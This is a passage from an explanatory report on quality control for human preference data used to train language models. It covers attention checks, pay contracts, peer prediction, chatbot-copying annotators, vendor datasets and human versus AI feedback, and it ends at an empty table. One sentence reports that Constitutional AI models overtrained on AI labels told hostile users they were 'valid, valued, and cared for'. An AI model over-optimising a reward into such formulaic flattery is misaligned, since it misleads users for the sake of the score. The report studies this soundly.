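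It is not clear that repeats work better than the expert check. Researchers at Anthropic agreed with their annotators 63% of the time, and researchers at OpenAI agreed with theirs 77% of the time in the second summarisation project. These rates imply c̄η values of 0.26 and 0.54, one below 0.36 and the other above it. The comparison is loose because the people and tasks were different.

Repeated items also fail to catch annotators who are inattentive but consistent, a case the theory rules out by treating all inattention as guessing. An annotator who always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent, and one who copies a language model is nearly so. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), GPT-4o and a human annotator each sorted the same news articles by topic twice. GPT-4o's agreement with itself was 0.93 and the human's was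 about 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An annotator who pasted every item into a chatbot would probably pass a consistency check more easily than one who did the work honestly.

Neither method measures attention directly, because the match rate depends on a product, c̄η or (1 − δ)η. A low rate may indicate a careless annotator or a batch of items that were hard to judge. A buyer can rank annotators who worked on similar items, but it can't estimate their attention without knowing how hard the items were.

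Gold items avoid some of this difficulty because one answer is clearly better. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that such items should also look like ordinary work. They choose candidates by taking the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident, and suggest that people then remove the bad ones. On most of six datasets, the reward model matched the existing human label in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons on which it was most confident.

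A study of 90 Prolific annotators compared disguised gold items with obvious attention checks common in surveys, such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got every check right did better on the ordinary items than those who missed one, and the difference was larger when the checks were gold items. This is evidence that gold items help sort annotators, but not that they make annotators work harder. An annotator who consults a model similar to the reward model that picked the gold items should find them easy to answer.

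### Paying for care that the buyer cannot see

Only the annotator knows how much care they took. Care takes effort, so an annotator paid a flat rate per item gains by hurrying. Economists call this a principal-agent problem with hidden effort. In Liu and colleagues' version, the annotator weighs the value of the pay against the effort of maintaining η, while the buyer weighs the value of better data against the pay. If the buyer could observe η, it could pay for the level that suited it best. Instead, it must base pay on n checked items, and the theory measures how much worse off this leaves the buyer.

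A threshold bonus pays a fixed extra sum to an annotator who passes at least k of the n checks. Linear pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. Both expose annotators to luck, and the theory assumes that they dislike it, so the buyer has to offer more on average to make the job acceptable. As the number of checks grows, the buyer's loss shrinks in proportion to

- 1/n with linear pay;
- 1/√(n log n) with a threshold bonus.

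Going from 100 checks to 10,000 would cut the loss about a hundredfold with linear pay but only about fourteenfold with a bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that no form of contract can beat the linear rate. Better checks also help. Halving c̄ (or 1 − δ) more than quadruples the number of checks needed to keep the loss at a given level. These results are rates of improvement, not amounts of money, so they do not show which contract costs less when the buyer makes only 50 checks.

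The bonus does worse because annotators can aim for the pass mark. Someone well above it is almost sure of the money and can relax. As the buyer makes more checks, luck matters less, and the annotator can settle closer to the mark without much risk. The chance of missing the bonus through bad luck therefore falls slowly. Annotators could not adjust their effort this way if they could choose only between a few fixed levels, such as "careful" and "careless". For that case, the economists Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii had already shown that the loss from a threshold bonus falls exponentially. Liu, Cai and colleagues also found the slow rate for a broader class of quality measures, which includes graded scores for written responses as well as passes and failures.

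The result changes if annotators care only about their average pay. Linear pay then achieves the ideal outcome with any number of checks, even one. But the weaker the check, the more steeply pay must rise with the measured pass rate. The slope is 2/c times the marginal cost of care, where c is c̄ or 1 − δ. At c = 0.2 the slope is ten times that cost, and the fixed base pay might have to be negative. The simulations by Liu and colleagues allow negative base pay, but a vendor can hardly charge an annotator whose measured pass rate is low by chance.

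When pay cannot fall below zero, a bonus may cost less than linear pay. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 annotators who cared only about average pay, and scored them by comparison with their co-workers. With a suitable scoring rule, a bonus for roughly the top quarter of scores produced the same effort for less money than the best linear scheme, and the saving grew with the effort required. This is probably because linear pay also rewards points that guessers earn by luck, whereas guessers seldom score high enough for a bonus. The finding is compatible with the result favoring linear pay, which does well when the main expense is compensating annotators for risk. A bonus can do better when the main expense is overpaying people who make little effort.

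Both theories describe an annotator who knows the rules and works out the best response to them. Real annotators may not know how many checks there are or what the pass mark is. A vendor that stops giving work to people who fail hidden checks is in effect using a threshold contract, with continued work as the bonus. The theory would then predict that annotators make just enough effort to stay on the project, provided they can tell roughly what the pass mark is.

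### Adding the vendor

Liu and colleagues model one company dealing directly with one annotator, so the effect of adding a vendor has to be inferred. The most obvious consequence is a second layer of hidden effort. The vendor cannot see how attentive its annotators are, and the lab cannot see how carefully the vendor checks them. The vendor pays for reviewers and repeated items, while much of the benefit goes to the lab. A vendor that cares only about profit will check only enough to get the batch accepted and win the next order.

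The lab, however, can judge a whole batch much more reliably than the vendor can judge one person. If 50 annotators each contribute 100 checkable items, the lab has 5,000, and chance shifts the average match rate by only about half a percentage point. The eight-point difference between η = 0.8 and η = 0.6 would be easy to see. The lab still needs to know how hard the comparisons were, or the vendor can blame a poor result on close comparisons.

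A vendor with thousands of annotators is less exposed to luck than any single annotator, so the theory favours tying the vendor's payment to measured quality and giving annotators steadier pay. But a vendor will work towards whatever the lab measures. If the lab accepts batches on the basis of inter-annotator agreement, the vendor can coach annotators to follow the same simple rule, or fill the batch with easy pairs. Either would raise agreement without making the labels more informative. Pilot batches and the threat of blacklisting restrain this only to the extent that the lab eventually notices the effect on its models.

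### Scoring annotators against one another

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005. It scores annotators by how well their labels predict those of other people who saw the same items, so it needs neither an expert nor known answers.

Paying annotators simply for matching each other's labels does not work. In an invented example, two careful annotators each mark 5% of comments as toxic, but they mark the same comment in only 2% of cases, so they agree on 94% of comments. An annotator who marks everything as harmless without reading it agrees with either of them on 95% of comments, and so earns more than they do.

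A method called correlated agreement corrects for this by subtracting the matches that would occur anyway. It takes the rate at which two annotators match on the same comment and subtracts the rate at which they match when each labels a different comment. The idle annotator scores 95% − 95% = 0. The careful pair would match on different comments 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so they score 3.5 points.

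A vendor that ranks annotators by raw agreement rewards them simply for matching others, even if the only reward is future work. It also risks losing conscientious annotators with minority tastes, which may be one reason OpenAI's reward model for summaries did not improve when the researchers left out the annotators who agreed least with the others.

Correlated agreement guarantees that honest work earns the highest average score as long as co-workers are honest too. The guarantee assumes that items are interchangeable and that honest labels are linked only by what careful people notice in the items. A shared shortcut breaks the second assumption. If everyone picks the longer response, their labels match on the same item but not across different items, so they score very well without reading anything. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), which compares peer-prediction schemes with direct checking,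 calls this potentially a very strong criticism, because signals that take little effort to observe exist in many real settings.

Another, older objection to peer prediction comes from *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), which proves that, for several well-known schemes, a buyer who combines peer prediction with spot checks needs at least as many spot checks as one who uses spot checks alone. This is a good argument for gold items wherever a trusted answer exists, but a weaker one for close preferences.

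Peer prediction can also fail to encourage honesty when bonuses depend on a threshold, since its guarantee concerns average scores. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues give an example with two items in which an honest annotator sometimes gets the lowest possible score, while someone who gives the same answer to both items never does. If the vendor dismisses anyone with that score, giving the same answer every time is safer, even though honesty earns a higher score on average. For labels with two options, they propose fixing in advance how often each answer may appear, randomly flipping some answers when an annotator exceeds the quota, and then counting matches. They prove that honest work then gives the best chance of reaching any threshold, if seeing an answer makes it more likely that a co-worker saw it too.

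### Discounting answers from a shared language model

Two annotators who take the shortcut of consulting the same chatbot will agree on many items, but the buyer learns nothing about human preferences from their agreement. The danger is greater when the chatbot is good. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that, in one set of preference labels, GPT-4's choices correlated more strongly with human choices than two experts' choices did with each other. Ordinary peer prediction could therefore reward annotators more for copying GPT-4 than for doing expert work.

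Their solution is to have a language model label the items too, and to apply correlated agreement separately within each group of items that the model gave the same answer. Among comparisons where the buyer's model chose A, an annotator who copied that model will have chosen A nearly every time. This annotator will match a co-worker about as often on different items as on the same one, so the score will be close to zero. Careful annotators will disagree with the model on some items, and if they are responding to something real, they will tend to disagree with it on the same ones, which earns them points.

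The strength of this protection depends on how well the buyer's model approximates the one the annotators used. To defeat every cheating strategy, the answers from the buyer's model would have to account for nearly all the correlation between the annotators' copied answers, and between those answers and the truth. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this condition with five language models and found that it generally did not hold, even when the buyer and the cheating annotators used the same model.

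A weaker condition is enough against simple cheating, in which annotators work honestly on some items and copy a chatbot's answers or guess on the rest. After the buyer controls for its own model's answers, human labels must still be more strongly related to one another than copied answers are to human labels or to other copied answers. This generally held when the buyer used the same model as the cheating annotators, but could fail when the models differed. A buyer who doesn't know which chatbot annotators use can compute a score for each likely chatbot and keep the lowest.

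To test detection, Zhang, Pang and colleagues replaced some of the real annotators in existing datasets with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. The results below come from 10,461 preference comparisons by people recruited on Prolific. Each figure is the chance that an honest annotator scores higher than a cheat, so guessing would give 50%.

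| Scoring method | Average over simulated crowds | Tenth percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | 65% | 40% |
| Correlated agreement | 70% | 43% |
| Correlated agreement, adjusted for GPT-4 | 85% | 77% |

The adjustment helped much less when people labeled comments for hatefulness, raising the average only from 84% to 85%. It is also unnecessary when there are few cheats or each uses a different chatbot, because older statistical methods can pick them out as unusual. The test treats all the original annotators as honest, which may not be true, and gives the buyer samples from the same model that the cheats copied.

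The models in the test, which also included GPT-3.5 and three small open ones, are now several generations old. A newer model might reproduce more of what careful people have in common, leaving less for the score to detect. Zhang, Pang and colleagues also warn that once models are much more accurate than people, the method could reward shared human mistakes. This matters less for questions of taste, where the buyer wants human opinion, than for questions like whether two drugs interact. A pharmacist who uses a chatbot to look up the interaction, confirms it and then chooses the same response as the buyer's model earns nothing for that agreement, although the label is correct and the work was honest.

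## Measurements of quality in vendor-made data

Labs seldom release the labels they buy, so outsiders can rarely measure the quality of a vendor's work. The chipmaker NVIDIA is an exception. It publishes preference datasets for anyone to use, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) names the vendors that supplied the annotators.

NVIDIA's dataset contains 40,476 comparisons of model responses by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI managed the annotators who judged responses to general, science and coding prompts. Translated, a translation company, managed those who judged responses in 13 languages other than English. NVIDIA took the prompts from public collections of real chatbot conversations and generated the responses with 17 models. Three to five annotators compared each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3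 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could also mark both responses as invalid.

For the previous version, *HelpSteer2* (2024), annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. NVIDIA later published 9,125 direct comparisons as HelpSteer2-Preference, which Wang and colleagues use as a benchmark for the new data.

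### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement includes matches that would occur anyway, and the usual correction is Cohen's kappa. It compares the observed agreement pₒ with pₑ, the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance if each kept using the labels at the same rates:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a chatbot should apply a user's remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. On whether a remembered preference applied to a situation, agreement was slightly lower, at 99.25%, but kappa was 0.985 because the two possible answers were about equally common, which put chance agreement at about 50%.

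Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with a weighted kappa, which gives larger disagreements more weight. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between two annotators on the same comparison to the average squared gap expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 for the whole dataset, and they regard anything above 0.8 as strong reliability.

| Subset | Vendor | Comparisons | Extra entry requirement | Weighted kappa | Preferred responses longer by |
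|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | 18,638 | None | 0.896 | 8.7% |
| Science | Scale AI | 4,918 | Relevant degree | 0.894 | 10.6% |
| Code | Scale AI | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 | 19.4% |
| Multilingual | Translated | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 | 3.6% |

The weighting can penalize a disagreement about which response is better as lightly as a disagreement about how much better it is, even though which response is better matters most to a reward model. A slight preference for the first response (−1) and a slight preference for the second (1) are two points apart, as are a slight and a strong preference for the same response.

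### What the filter does to the figures

The kappas also describe only the labels that survived a filter. For each comparison, Wang and colleagues did the following:

- They discarded it if even one annotator had marked the responses as invalid.
- They kept the three labels that were closest to one another and dropped the rest.
- They discarded the comparison if those three labels were still more than two points apart.
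- They averaged the three labels and rounded to the nearest whole number.

This procedure would produce a high kappa from almost any labels. Suppose five annotators ignored the responses and each picked one of the six scores at random. At least three would favour the same response, and labels that favour the same response are never more than two points apart, so the filter would accept every comparison. The weighted kappa of the labels it kept would be between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on whether the gap between −1 and 1 counts as one step or two.

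A kappa of 0.89 after this filter is poor evidence that NVIDIA's annotators were careful, although the performance of its reward models shows that they were not guessing. Wang and colleagues attribute the figure partly to the filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control. To judge the vendors, a buyer would need the kappa before filtering and the number of comparisons that the filter rejected. For example, with only three annotators per comparison, all answering at random, the filter would reject about 72% of comparisons. The unfiltered agreement rates that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2022, 73% and 63% respectively, are better evidence about the annotators, though they look less impressive.

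The filter makes sense when a comparison has a right answer, since the majority is usually more accurate than any one person. It does more harm when people legitimately disagree. If three annotators find the first response much better and two find the second much better, the filter keeps only the three matching labels, and the comparison enters the dataset as if everyone had agreed.

Training on majority votes also exaggerates preferences. If 60% of people prefer a response, a majority of a random panel of five will prefer it 68% of the time, and the gap between the two reward scores in the Bradley-Terry formula grows from 0.41 to 0.77. If 90% prefer it, a majority will do so 99% of the time, and the gap grows from 2.20 to 4.75. Careless guessing by labelers shrinks the gap, so the two errors may partly cancel out, but a lab can't count on that.

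### Two vendors, two patterns of labels

To test the data, Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They evaluated them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks on which a reward model must pick the better of two responses. The best scores were 82.4% and 73.7%, about ten points above the best reward models in the papers that introduced the benchmarks. Some of that gain came from the starting model. The same Llama model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference scored 77.3% and 68.6%, so the new data raised each score by about five points.

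The reward model that scored best on RM-Bench was trained only on the multilingual comparisons from Translated, and the one that scored best on JudgeBench was trained only on the comparisons from Scale AI. Training on the full dataset gave 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench, only slightly better than training on the older dataset, which is less than a quarter of the size.

Scale AI's annotators tended to call one response plainly better, so their scores cluster around −2 and 2, while Translated's annotators more often called it slightly better, and their scores cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to make strong judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the responses closer in quality. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that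 ChatGPT users shared before April 2023, when people may have asked simpler questions in languages the chatbot handled poorly.

The code prompts weaken the second explanation. They also came from ShareGPT, yet their scores have the same two peaks as the rest of Scale AI's work. But coding questions may produce clearer winners. Nationality is another possible cause, since people in different countries may use rating scales differently. About 57% of the annotators for general questions were in the United States, while Translated's were spread over dozens of countries. NVIDIA could test these explanations by sending the same English comparisons to both vendors.

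The difference affects training, whatever its cause. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that gives strong preferences more weight, so a vendor whose annotators avoid strong scores has less influence per comparison. They also left out comparisons that averaged to zero, which are more common when annotators hedge.

The reward models also differed in their bias toward longer responses. The reward model trained on Scale AI's labels picked the better response 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the worse one was wordy. The accuracy of the reward model trained on Translated's labels fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. Annotators were instructed to usually ignore length and to lean towards the shorter response in a tie. They still preferred longer responses on average, perhaps because these contained more relevant information.

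Wang and colleagues then used the reward models to train chatbots. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 test conversations, Llama's responses had averaged about 1,800 characters. Training with the reward model based on Scale AI's labels raised the average to 6,900, while training with the one based on Translated's labels left it about the same. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, gave the chatbot with the longer responses a higher score, 9.24 against 8.81.

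The vendors could be the reason for this, but so could the languages, prompts and some of the instructions, which also differed. A lab that changes vendors, or splits an order between two, should still check whether its model's style changes.

### Consistent labels that measure the wrong thing

Code has the highest annotator agreement (kappa) of the four subsets, but a reward model trained on it alone picked the correct program only 54.8% of the time on JudgeBench's coding problems, where guessing would give 50%. Wang and colleagues think this is because they asked annotators to reward helpful comments and good coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark tests only whether the program works.

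*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes this problem with two terms from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to. Kappa is evidence only of reliability, because annotators can agree when they share a misreading of the instructions or a shortcut, such as rewarding summaries that copy the source.

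One check on validity is to compare a vendor's annotators with trusted experts. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta did this for a dataset about whether chatbots write like native speakers of 47 language varieties. An unnamed outside vendor recruited people from the relevant regions and tested their fluency. At least three annotators graded each pair of responses from 1 to 5, for prompts such as how to ask politely for a second helping at a friend's family gathering. Meta also hired its own expert for 43 of the varieties. These experts attended live training and had two or three question sessions a week, while the vendor's staff had one.

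The experts graded a portion of the responses, and Meta compared their grades with the vendor's in regular quality reports. The comparison revealed severe errors, misinterpretations and blind spots, and Meta used the findings to correct the work. For the test set, the researchers used the expert's grade wherever they had one. However, a single expert per language is a better authority on grammar or local facts than on whether a joke sounds natural.

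MENLO's main measure of quality is again agreement among annotators, which Whitehouse and colleagues report as Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle any number of annotators and missing labels. Alpha averaged 0.84, which is high, but an alpha of 0.84 on this dataset is compatible with very unreliable verdicts about individual pairs. When GPT-4.1 graded the responses one at a time, its alpha with the human annotators was also 0.84, even though it gave the correct grade only 38% of the time. It matched the human verdict on which response was better, or whether they tied, 42% of the time, against 33% for random guessing.

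### Mistakes and differences of opinion

If annotators disagree, the buyer still has to find out why. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity.

Any of the five could produce the same disagreement between two pharmacists judging the ibuprofen answers. One may have made an error, such as misreading a response. The guidelines may be unclear about whether a curt but safe answer should win. The question may omit the patient's other illnesses, so neither pharmacist can tell which advice is safer. The pharmacists may value caution differently, or they may disagree because they trained in different places and see different patients.

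More training can reduce errors, and better guidelines can reduce ambiguity, as they did in MENLO's pilot. At first, even the researchers could not reliably agree on whether a response suited the local culture. After they rewrote the prompts and guidelines, the share of grades within one point of each other rose from 75% to 84% across five languages, although agreement in Italian fell from 79% to 71%.

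When annotators have different values, pushing them to agree loses information. A lab might want to know that a third of pharmacists find an answer too cautious, so that it can offer users a choice or avoid training the model to be certain. Wang and colleagues write that large disagreements suggest a task was too subjective or that annotators overlooked something important, but their filter treats both cases alike. Harvey and colleagues note that agreement may not be a meaningful measure for preference tasks.

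Giving annotators the same item more than once tests their attention and helps distinguish noise from real differences of opinion. Annotators who agree with themselves much more often than with one another probably hold different but stable views. If they contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict others, most of the disagreement is noise.

Human feedback data contains some noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines PRISM, a public dataset in which people talked with chatbots and scored the responses out of 100. It identifies 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points between occasions. The largest difference was 90 points. These cases came from a search for inconsistencies, so they do not show how common the problem is. The ten people who rejudged chatbot responses after three days were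 also often inconsistent, so a lab that treated every disagreement as a difference in values would preserve a good deal of noise.

### Annotators who consult a chatbot

Labels can also be consistent and sensible when a language model, rather than a person, produced them. NVIDIA let its annotators use search engines but not language models, and both vendors took measures to enforce the ban. Most published evidence on how often annotators break such rules comes from open crowd marketplaces.

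In 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using a model for open-ended questions.

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, mostly in language technology. Of these, 100 had paid crowdworkers for written answers, and 44 of the 100 had noticed answers from a language model. This means that 44% of researchers had seen it happen at least once, not that 44% of workers did it. Among those with more than five years' experience the figure was 60%, perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at spotting it. (Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to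 fill in parts of the survey itself.)

The researchers who noticed had relied on weak signals:

- 64% mentioned a writing style that sounded like AI, and 43% mentioned answers that were too fluent or generic.
- 64% noticed workers finishing unusually fast, which is a good reason to distrust an answer but may only indicate haste.
- 32% saw very similar answers from different workers, and the same share found leftover formatting marks, one of the clearer signs.
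- 20% had workers who volunteered that they had used AI.
- 11% used detection software, which becomes much less accurate when someone paraphrases the text.

A worker who uses a model can avoid most of these signs by prompting it carefully, while an honest worker with a formal style may trigger them. Of the researchers who noticed model-written answers, 39% had rejected submissions, 39% had blocked workers, and 14% had kept the suspect answers in their data without any special treatment.

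These figures may not apply to managed vendors. A vendor can verify identities, control the software, monitor the same person over many weeks and cut off an annotator's steady income. A researcher running one short study can't easily do any of this. But a vendor's annotators may work much longer hours on harder tasks, which makes using a chatbot more tempting, and they have more time to learn what the checks detect.

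Preference labels also give investigators less to examine than essays do, because a click has no writing style. NVIDIA required annotators to explain their preferences in writing, but its guidelines told them to avoid the first person, make no grammatical mistakes and begin with a set phrase such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2". Even honest annotators who follow these rules produce the fluent, impersonal and repetitive text that researchers treat as a sign of AI.

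## Experiments comparing human feedback with AI feedback

A lab could save money by collecting preference labels from an AI model instead of human annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, estimates that one human preference label costs about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes over $10, while a label from a leading model costs less than a cent.

The saving is worthwhile only if the cheaper AI labels train a model equally well. The textbook describes human data as noisy but low in bias, which is an advantage because collecting more labels reduces noise but not bias. Several experiments since 2022 have tested how much this advantage matters.

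### The first substitutions

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels about harm with AI labels but kept human labels about helpfulness. A model trained with human feedback only to be helpful first answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. It then criticised and rewrote each response four times, each time in light of one of 16 written principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten responses. That model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a language model picked the less harmful one under a randomly drawn principle. This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm, which the researchers combined with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train a single reward model.

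Workers from Surge AI talked to the finished models and compared their responses. They judged the model trained on AI labels less harmful than the one trained on human labels, at a similar level of helpfulness. But Anthropic's test favoured the model trained on AI labels, because it applied a newer standard than the one used for the human labels. The annotators who made the human labels had considered only harm, and they tended to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". The Surge workers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses.

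The experiment is better evidence of how easily a lab can revise its labeling criteria. Rewriting a principle takes minutes, while changing the instructions for human annotators means collecting the labels again. Bai and colleagues listed this among their reasons for trying AI feedback. But models trained for too long on AI labels began telling people who sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

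Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a cleaner experiment at Google. They took OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries and Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They gave PaLM 2 each pair in both orders because the order tends to affect a model's choice. They then used the reward models to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2, and people judged the results.

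| Task and measure | Before training | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of responses judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the model trained with AI feedback over the one trained with human feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither result is distinguishable from a tie. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. Training on both AI and human labels did no better than training on human labels alone.

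The human labels were a modest standard for comparison, at least for dialogue. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the annotators on only 63% of a sample of that data, so better-managed annotators might have beaten PaLM 2. The AI labels also depended partly on human ones, because Lee and colleagues chose the wording of PaLM 2's instructions by checking its answers against 3,000 to 4,000 human labels for each task. Still, PaLM 2 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably do at least as well on tasks that most people can judge in a minute or two.

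### Paying people for the difficult comparisons

A lab need not choose one source for every item. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested a way to find the few comparisons on which a person is most useful. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, and the lab trains a reward model on those labels.
2. The lab ranks the comparisons by how strongly the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's choice. Weak or negative support suggests that the pair was hard or that GPT-4o got it wrong.
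3. Where the scores contradict the label most strongly, the lab simply reverses it. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted several times, and on the AI labels that look safest. The process then repeats.

Xu and colleagues tried this on the same two data sources that Lee and colleagues used, and trained chatbots on the results. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, preferred the trained chatbot's response to the starting model's.

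| Labels | Anthropic dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Training on GPT-4o's labels did not improve dialogue, although Lee and colleagues had found AI and human labels equally good for helpful dialogue from the same source. The two studies used different labelers, training methods and judges, so either result could depend on the set-up. The targeted labels did better than a full set of human labels, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to leaving out noisy and biased labels.

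This experiment took its human labels from the existing datasets, so it doesn't show how annotators would cope with a queue made up entirely of difficult pairs. A vendor would also find the annotators' work harder to check, because it builds gold items from comparisons with a clear winner, and the lab would now give those to the AI.

Spending can fall by less than the number of labels if the remaining labels cost more each. A lab that replaced 100,000 labels at $1 each with 6,000 difficult ones at $10 each would buy 94% fewer labels but spend only 40% less.

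In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the company Skywork AI used human labels to clean up a far larger collection of 40 million comparisons. They had gathered these from public datasets, and many had been labeled by language models. In each of eight rounds, annotators checked some comparisons by hand, and language models labeled others using similar human-checked examples as a guide. The researchers then tested a reward model against the human labels and looked for more comparisons like the ones it got wrong. This stage covered about a million comparisons.

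The second stage involved no people. Reward models from the first stage, one of them trained only on human-checked labels, sorted the remaining comparisons into reliable and doubtful, and language models relabeled many of the doubtful ones. The final training set had 26 million comparisons. A reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.0 on JudgeBench, about six points above the best model trained on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data.

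To find out what the people had contributed, Liu and colleagues repeated the first round with parts of the process missing. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points. A further test varied what the annotators had to work with:

| What annotators had | Gain over the starting reward model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 |
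| Also a model-written description of the task and what to look for | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, code execution and leading chatbots | 3.2 |

Each row used a different sample of comparisons, and the samples already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain may not be real. Unaided annotators were hardly more useful than the language models. Most of the gain came from annotators who looked up facts and had code run before deciding. They could also consult a chatbot, as long as they made the final judgment themselves. NVIDIA had banned its annotators from using chatbots. A ban helps a lab learn what people like, but it may lower the quality of labels for correctness.

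### Who writes the rubric

Labs could also have a language model write their rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested this on HealthBench, which already had rubrics written by physicians. They trained copies of the same small model on about 3,500 of the conversations, using a different source of reward for each copy, and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
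|---|---|
| A judge model's 1-to-10 score | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues regard the last two results as comparable. In another test, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, almost the same as with the physicians' rubrics. In a separate set of runs, the model-written warnings about likely mistakes did not improve the score, which was 37.2% with or without them. The researchers suggest that predicting a model's worst errors often takes human intuition and expertise.

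Scale AI sells expert-written rubrics, so it had no commercial reason to find that model-written rubrics were as good. But it also sells expert answers, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the model needs expert guidance, such as a good reference answer.

Model-written rubrics have since improved. *RubricHub* (2026) reports a HealthBench score of 62.1 after training on its own automatically generated rubrics, compared with 47.7 after training on the set that Gunjal and colleagues released. Models wrote both sets, so the difference does not show whether expert-written rubrics would have done better.

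A second vendor, Handshake, published a method of this kind in October. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-5.1 write five rubrics for a task and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's responses from a weak model's. GPT-5.1 then tries to write a bad response that the rubric would miss, and a response that meets every criterion but is still incomplete. The method adds criteria to catch any such responses it finds. It then deletes criteria that the weak model passes clearly more often than the strong one, and any that an evasive answer could satisfy.

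To compare the results with expert rubrics, the researchers used each rubric to rank responses from eight other models, some newer than GPT-5.1. The average correlation between rankings was 0.43 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones) over four benchmarks in health, finance, law, consumer advice and other fields. For a single draft from GPT-5.1, it was 0.36. Both correlations look low, though two experts who wrote rubrics independently might not agree closely either. The researchers excluded chemistry from one benchmark because the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision.

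Tkachenko and colleagues also trained a model on their rubrics. It scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than one trained with the best rival automatic method, but they did not include a model trained on physicians' rubrics. They recommend that experts always review the output, and add that reviewing takes far less time than writing from scratch. Their company recruits experts and is paid for the experts' time, so it benefits from the recommendation, but the claim about time saved runs against its financial interest.

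The best evidence for human rubrics comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at City University of Hong Kong, Tencent and elsewhere. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses and had annotators write a rubric for each prompt without seeing the responses. Language models then chose the better response in each pair, using either the annotators' rubric or one the model had written itself.

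| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
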